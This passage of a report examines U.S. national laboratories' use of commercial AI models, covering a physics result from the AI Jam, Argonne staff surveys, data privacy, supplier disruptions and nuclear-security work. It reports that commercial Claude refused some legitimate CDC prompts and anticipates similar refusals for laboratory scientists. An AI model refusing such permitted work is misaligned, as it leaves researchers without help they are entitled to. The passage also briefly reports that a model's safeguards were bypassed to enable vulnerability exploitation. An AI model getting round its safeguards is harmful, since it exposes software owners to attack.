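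The model could not get beyond q = 3, and Yin found the general solution himself. He noticed that the cases of two and three states both ended in a 2 × 2 matrix. Renaming the states makes no difference to the physics, and he realized that the largest eigenvalue must belong to the part of the problem that treats all states alike. In that part, all that matters about a pair of neighboring spins is whether they match. This leaves two possibilities, and therefore a 2 × 2 matrix for any q. Its diagonal entries are u and v, and both of its other entries are w:

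u = xy², v = x + q − 2, w = y√(q − 1)

Here x = e^(βJ₂) and y = e^(βJ₁/2), where β is larger at lower temperatures. The entry u covers a matching pair followed by another matching pair, v covers two successive pairs that do not match, and w covers a change from one kind to the other. The largest eigenvalue is

λ = (u + v)/2 + √[((u − v)/2)² + w²].

If the spins do not interact, x and y both equal 1 and the formula gives λ = q. This is correct, because each new spin can then take any of the q states. Yin used the solution to study chains with q as large as a million, for which the original matrix would have a trillion rows.

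The final argument is short, and an expert could have found it without AI. But according to Yin, physicists had hesitated even to start on three states because the algebra looked endless, and the model's speed made it worth trying. The model's main contribution was a worked example from which he could see the pattern. Other physicists can check the mathematics, so the result, unlike a productivity rating, does not depend on anyone's impression of the model. *Physical Review B* published the paper, which Brookhaven National Laboratory describes as the first to come out of the AI Jam.

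One success does not show how often such a collaboration would work. In their September 2025 slides, Cappello and colleagues cite TPBench, a set of 57 theoretical physics problems. The o3-mini models solved about half of the advanced graduate problems, but most of the research-level ones remained unsolved. The models tested made mistakes in algebra and logic and had trouble correcting themselves. Yin's close supervision dealt with these same weaknesses.

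### The follow-up report

On the day of the AI Jam, OpenAI promised a follow-up report on the findings. Pacific Northwest repeated the promise on 18 March 2025 and said the report would cover how scientists can use AI models. Neither the laboratories nor OpenAI appears to have published it.

OpenAI issued a short summary that gives the number of scientists, questions and prompts and lists subjects the scientists explored, such as the cybersecurity of the energy grid and calculations for nuclear forensics. It does not report how many answers were right. Madireddy's slides from an Argonne training program in August 2025 are the closest thing to published results from the event as a whole. They include a chart of average skill scores from an AI judge, but no examples of good and bad answers, which would help a scientist decide when to trust a model.

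The AI Jam's restrictions on naming models may have made it harder to write a useful report. Oak Ridge published the results of its nuclear workshop, including the failures, within about four months.

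## Should national laboratories rely on commercial models?

A laboratory relies on a commercial model if some of its work would stop or get worse when the supplier changed the model, withdrew it or raised its price. It can use a model heavily without relying on it. Weiguo Yin worked out his solution to the Potts model with help from o3-mini-high, but the formula would still hold if OpenAI deleted o3-mini-high. Wagman and colleagues interviewed a data scientist at Argonne who had built a workflow that would stop without a language model of some kind. The model turned his plain-language settings into code, which went straight to the computer that analyzed his data.

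Few people at Argonne were in his position in 2024. Of the 66 employees who answered Wagman and colleagues' survey that spring, 19 agreed that language models had become essential to their workflow. The survey went out through mailing lists and talks, so it probably attracted people who already liked AI. Fewer than 10% of all employees used Argo in any month up to August, although the number of monthly users nearly tripled between the second month and the last. Reliance has presumably grown since then, because staff can now build their own applications on Argo's models.

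The case for accepting reliance on commercial models has three premises. OpenAI, Anthropic and some of Argonne's staff believe the companies' models are better than what a laboratory can build or host. Many scientists believe an expert can still check the work. When Argonne set up Argo, it assumed that a laboratory can get terms that protect its data and keep the service running.

### Are the companies' models better than the alternatives?

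Argonne's staff gave some good evidence that outside services were more capable than Argo, the laboratory's in-house service, which still ran on GPT-3.5 during the study. A safety manager told Wagman and colleagues that the attraction of going outside the laboratory's network was "just obvious based on capability". A manager of scientists said he used ChatGPT instead of Argo, though never with sensitive data. A weak in-house service can therefore create a privacy problem, because staff may take their questions elsewhere.

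In September 2024, Rick Stevens, who later helped lead the AI Jam, argued for a large DOE initiative called FASST. His slides, *Frontier AI for Science, Security and Technology*, describe how foundation models (large models adaptable to many tasks) could condense the knowledge in millions of papers, write experimental protocols for robots and propose hypotheses. DOE laboratories had already begun to build such models specifically for science. The slides also cite a bill from Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski that would have given DOE $12 billion over five years, but it did not become law.

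One passage in the slides, on computing for nuclear weapons, explains why a general commercial model might not be enough. Weapons scientists often have little data and need much greater accuracy than industry or universities usually do.

In the AI Jam, by contrast, the companies supplied the models, and the laboratories supplied hard questions and people who could judge the answers. A laboratory can do this and also build its own models, but building them needs steady public money. The Manchin–Murkowski bill would have provided an average of $2.4 billion a year, as much as the Genesis Mission's 11 partners committed in total in October 2026.

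Argonne has an alternative to buying access. In May 2026 it announced a service that runs language models on its own computers, including Sophia and Metis. Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne Launches First Large-Scale AI Inference Service for Open Science* lists AuroraGPT, the laboratory's own model, alongside open-weight models from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Researchers at several other DOE laboratories can log in with their usual credentials. One application, ChemGraph, uses the service to manage multi-step molecular simulations.

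Argonne can keep using the models it has already downloaded, but Google, Meta and OpenAI could stop releasing new ones for download, and Argonne's copies would gradually fall behind. AuroraGPT offers some protection against that. It is hard to tell how much, because Argonne's announcement does not compare AuroraGPT's performance with that of commercial models.

The announcement also omits the versions of the open-weight models it lists (Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and OpenAI's GPT-OSS), so it does not show how far the service is behind the best commercial models.

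Any such gap matters mainly for work that only the newest models can do. A researcher who wants help with routine code or a summary of some papers may lose little by using an older or weaker model. Better performance is therefore a good reason to buy access for the hardest problems, but a weaker reason to use the companies' models for everything.

### Can scientists still check the work?

Sometimes researchers only need to check the answer. Any physicist can go through Yin's algebra without knowing what o3-mini-high contributed. In other cases the model's output is the evidence, such as when a team has a model sort thousands of papers by topic and then reports the totals. Other researchers then need to be able to repeat the procedure with the same model.

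Commercial models make that difficult. A company can retire a model, or change it without changing its name. It may also add a system prompt, instructions that the model receives before the user's question, without publishing the text or announcing changes. These instructions can make a large difference, and may have done so when Argonne compared o1-preview with GPT-4o.

The problem is smaller when a laboratory's own programs call the model, as Argo allows. The laboratory then writes most of the instructions itself and can often ask for a particular dated version, but the company decides how long to offer that version. With an open-weight model, the laboratory can keep the exact file for as long as it likes. This makes an experiment easier to repeat, but it doesn't make the answers more accurate or the model's reasoning easier to follow.

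Under Argo's privacy rules, Argonne does not keep the questions or answers, so if a scientist forgets to save a conversation, nobody can later reconstruct what the model contributed to a paper. The AI Jam handled this better by asking participants to keep full records.

The most common worry in the survey, raised by 29 of the 66 respondents (44%), was the models' reliability, including false information and made-up citations. Fourteen (21%) were concerned that colleagues would trust the models too much. Respondents who felt they understood the technology worried about other people rather than themselves. One had seen "very smart researchers" use a model as a search engine to verify information. These figures come from written answers to open questions, so they leave out anyone who had the same worry but didn't mention it.

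Scientists in the interviews thought the models were not reliable enough for technical information unless an expert could spot the mistakes. Laboratories employ many such experts, so they are better placed than most organizations to use these tools. They would lose this advantage if they used AI to employ fewer experts. Only three survey respondents (5%) mentioned job losses, and most managers expected to hire about as many people, but with different skills. However, one manager thought his group might need slightly fewer of the scientists who run instruments and help interpret the data, and these scientists are among the people most likely to notice a model's mistakes.

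Similar concerns came up in February 2026, when more than 400 people from universities and philanthropy met to discuss the Genesis Mission. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Summaries of Participant Breakout Sessions* (2026), participants argued that ensuring AI-driven discoveries are trustworthy was harder than producing them quickly. In fields such as national security, they considered a model's output useless without rigorous validation and a measure of its uncertainty. They also suggested universities as neutral evaluators, because mission-driven laboratories and companies selling products may not be suited to the role.

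They were talking about AI in science generally, and they do not criticize the agreements with OpenAI or Anthropic in their summary. The suggestion still applies well to the AI Jam, whose rules deny university researchers access to the records.

### Who sees the data

All 22 Argonne employees whom Wagman and colleagues interviewed had some concern about privacy or security, as did 28 of the 66 survey respondents (42%). Many of them found Argo reassuring. Twelve respondents said they were not worried as long as they used tools the laboratory had approved. Three others thought such tools were safer but preferred the features of commercial ones.

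Staff disagreed most about unpublished research. Many were happy to paste pieces of code into a commercial chatbot, but one scientist said he would never do so. Several wondered whether giving a chatbot an unpublished paper might count as publishing it, which would bring it under export control rules, and nobody seemed sure.

Argo and much of the AI Jam both used OpenAI's models, but only the AI Jam's rules let the company train on scientists' conversations. A scientist therefore can't judge a service's privacy from the name of its model. The AI Jam's terms were reasonable for a single day of work on problems chosen because they were not sensitive, but they would be unsuitable for everyday work.

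In Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic has no back door into its technology once a customer is running it in a national security system (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). Claude Gov, the version for such customers, gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores. Livermore's laboratory-wide service was a different product, Claude for Enterprise, so these findings about privacy do not automatically apply to it.

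The ordinary version can also hinder legitimate work. In 2025, commercial Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Anthropic worked with the government and outside partners to fix the problem, and the court found no sign that the CDC was unhappy with the result. Laboratory scientists who study pathogens or nuclear materials could easily encounter similar refusals.

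### Whether access will last

Laboratories that used Claude had an early warning in February 2026, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to drop Anthropic. In early March, an NNSA spokesperson said DOE was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses" of the company's technology (Salem 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). The health department went further and disabled its employees' access to Claude (NOTUS, *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic’s Claude*).

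Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also announced that no contractor doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic. Since contractors run the national laboratories, this could have affected a laboratory even if DOE did nothing. *Can your lab still use Claude?* (Buntz, 2026) described compliance officers at federally funded laboratories and defense contractors trying to work out what the announcement covered. Because of the uncertainty, organizations were freezing new uses of Claude and testing other models.

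The March injunction covered DOE and other agencies, according to Kilpatrick Townsend's *Anthropic Granted Preliminary Injunction by Federal Court Regarding “Supply Chain Risk” Designation*. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California delayed the injunction's effect by seven days, so the ban could have applied until early April. In August the court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, but for the government on certain claims about agencies that had taken no relevant action or only interim measures. DOE's review may fit that description. There is no public evidence that laboratory scientists lost access to Claude.

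A second interruption came on 12 June, when the Commerce Department blocked foreign nationals from using Anthropic's new models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let the model find software vulnerabilities and potentially exploit them. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*. The restrictions ended on the night of 30 June, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). Fable 5 then became widely available, but only US organizations with government approval could use Mythos 5.

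No laboratory is known to have suffered from this either. Anthropic had released the models only days earlier, so few people could have built anything on them. Losing a model that a laboratory had used for a year would have been much more disruptive. Even a ban limited to foreign nationals would have caused trouble, because the laboratories employ many of them and research teams would have had to split their work. Some government users did suffer that month. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026) covers one case at the National Security Agency, which is not a DOE laboratory.

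Both interruptions began with the government that funds the laboratories. A contract with Anthropic could not have prevented them, and an open-weight model would not always have helped. The February directive covered all use of Anthropic's technology, so it would also have banned a copy on a laboratory's own machines. A second supplier would have helped both times. Argonne can get models from several developers through Ask Sage, but it then relies on Ask Sage as well.

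Price is a less obvious risk. Axios pointed out that the big AI companies offered their services to federal agencies cheaply in 2025, hoping for wide uptake. They could charge more once agencies depend on them, though competition and the option of running open-weight models should limit the increase.

Laboratories can prepare for all of this with modest effort. The Argonne data scientist wrote up his experience with different analysis techniques in text files for his model to read, and any capable model could use the same files. A laboratory could keep such files, along with test questions that have known answers, and try them on a second model every few months to learn how much worse its work would get if it had to switch. With that precaution, relying on commercial models seems reasonable for most unclassified research. It is much harder to defend for work that a laboratory cannot move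 to another model or cannot check without using a model.

### Nuclear-security work

Some people object to any use of a company's language model in work on nuclear weapons. Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety* called the nuclear weapons part of the January 2025 agreement potentially controversial. It also described the deal as an apparent attempt to win favor with the Trump administration, and noted that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had given $1 million to Trump's inauguration. This criticism of the partnership mainly concerns OpenAI's motives, and a company that wants political favor can still supply a useful tool.

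OpenAI answered that the work would help reduce the risk of nuclear war and secure nuclear materials and weapons, and that its researchers with security clearances would review the uses. That answer offers a purpose and some oversight, but it does not address the danger of mistakes. On a classified network, only a few people can catch errors like the backwards explanations o1-preview gave for its fusion capsule designs.

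The danger depends on what the model is used for. If it drafts code for a study of aging plutonium, scientists can check the results against experiments and older simulations. Relying on its advice about whether a weapon is safe would be far more dangerous, and neither Los Alamos nor NNSA has described using a model for that.

The AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) criticizes the use of generative AI to speed up the licensing of civil and military nuclear facilities while policymakers are also trying to loosen safety rules. This general argument about regulation would apply to the laboratories only if they used AI to prepare safety cases for their own facilities.

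It is also unclear whether OpenAI could refuse a use it disliked. Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department was partly about this. Salem, citing the *Washington Post*, writes that the dispute reached a crisis over whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a missile in a hypothetical nuclear attack. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had other suppliers who "would never hold any veto power" over it. OpenAI then agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network. Altman said the agreement banned domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force.

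DOE is a separate department and may have accepted different terms for Venado. But after what happened to Anthropic, OpenAI would take a considerable risk by turning down a nuclear project the government wanted, so its review is more likely to be advice than a veto.
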